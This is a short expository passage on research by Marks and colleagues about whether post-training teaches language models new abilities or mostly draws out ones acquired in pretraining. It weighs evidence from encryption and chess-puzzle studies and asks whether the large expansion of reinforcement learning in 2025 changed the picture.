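To test for rewriting, researchers need to teach something that pretraining couldn't have supplied. The evidence from such tests is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite work in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. They also cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Preference training probably relies more on selection than training in new skills does, because it mostly concerns qualities such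 as honesty, tone and helpfulness, which people have written about at length. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more chances to develop mechanisms of their own. Developers greatly expanded such training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful over that time.
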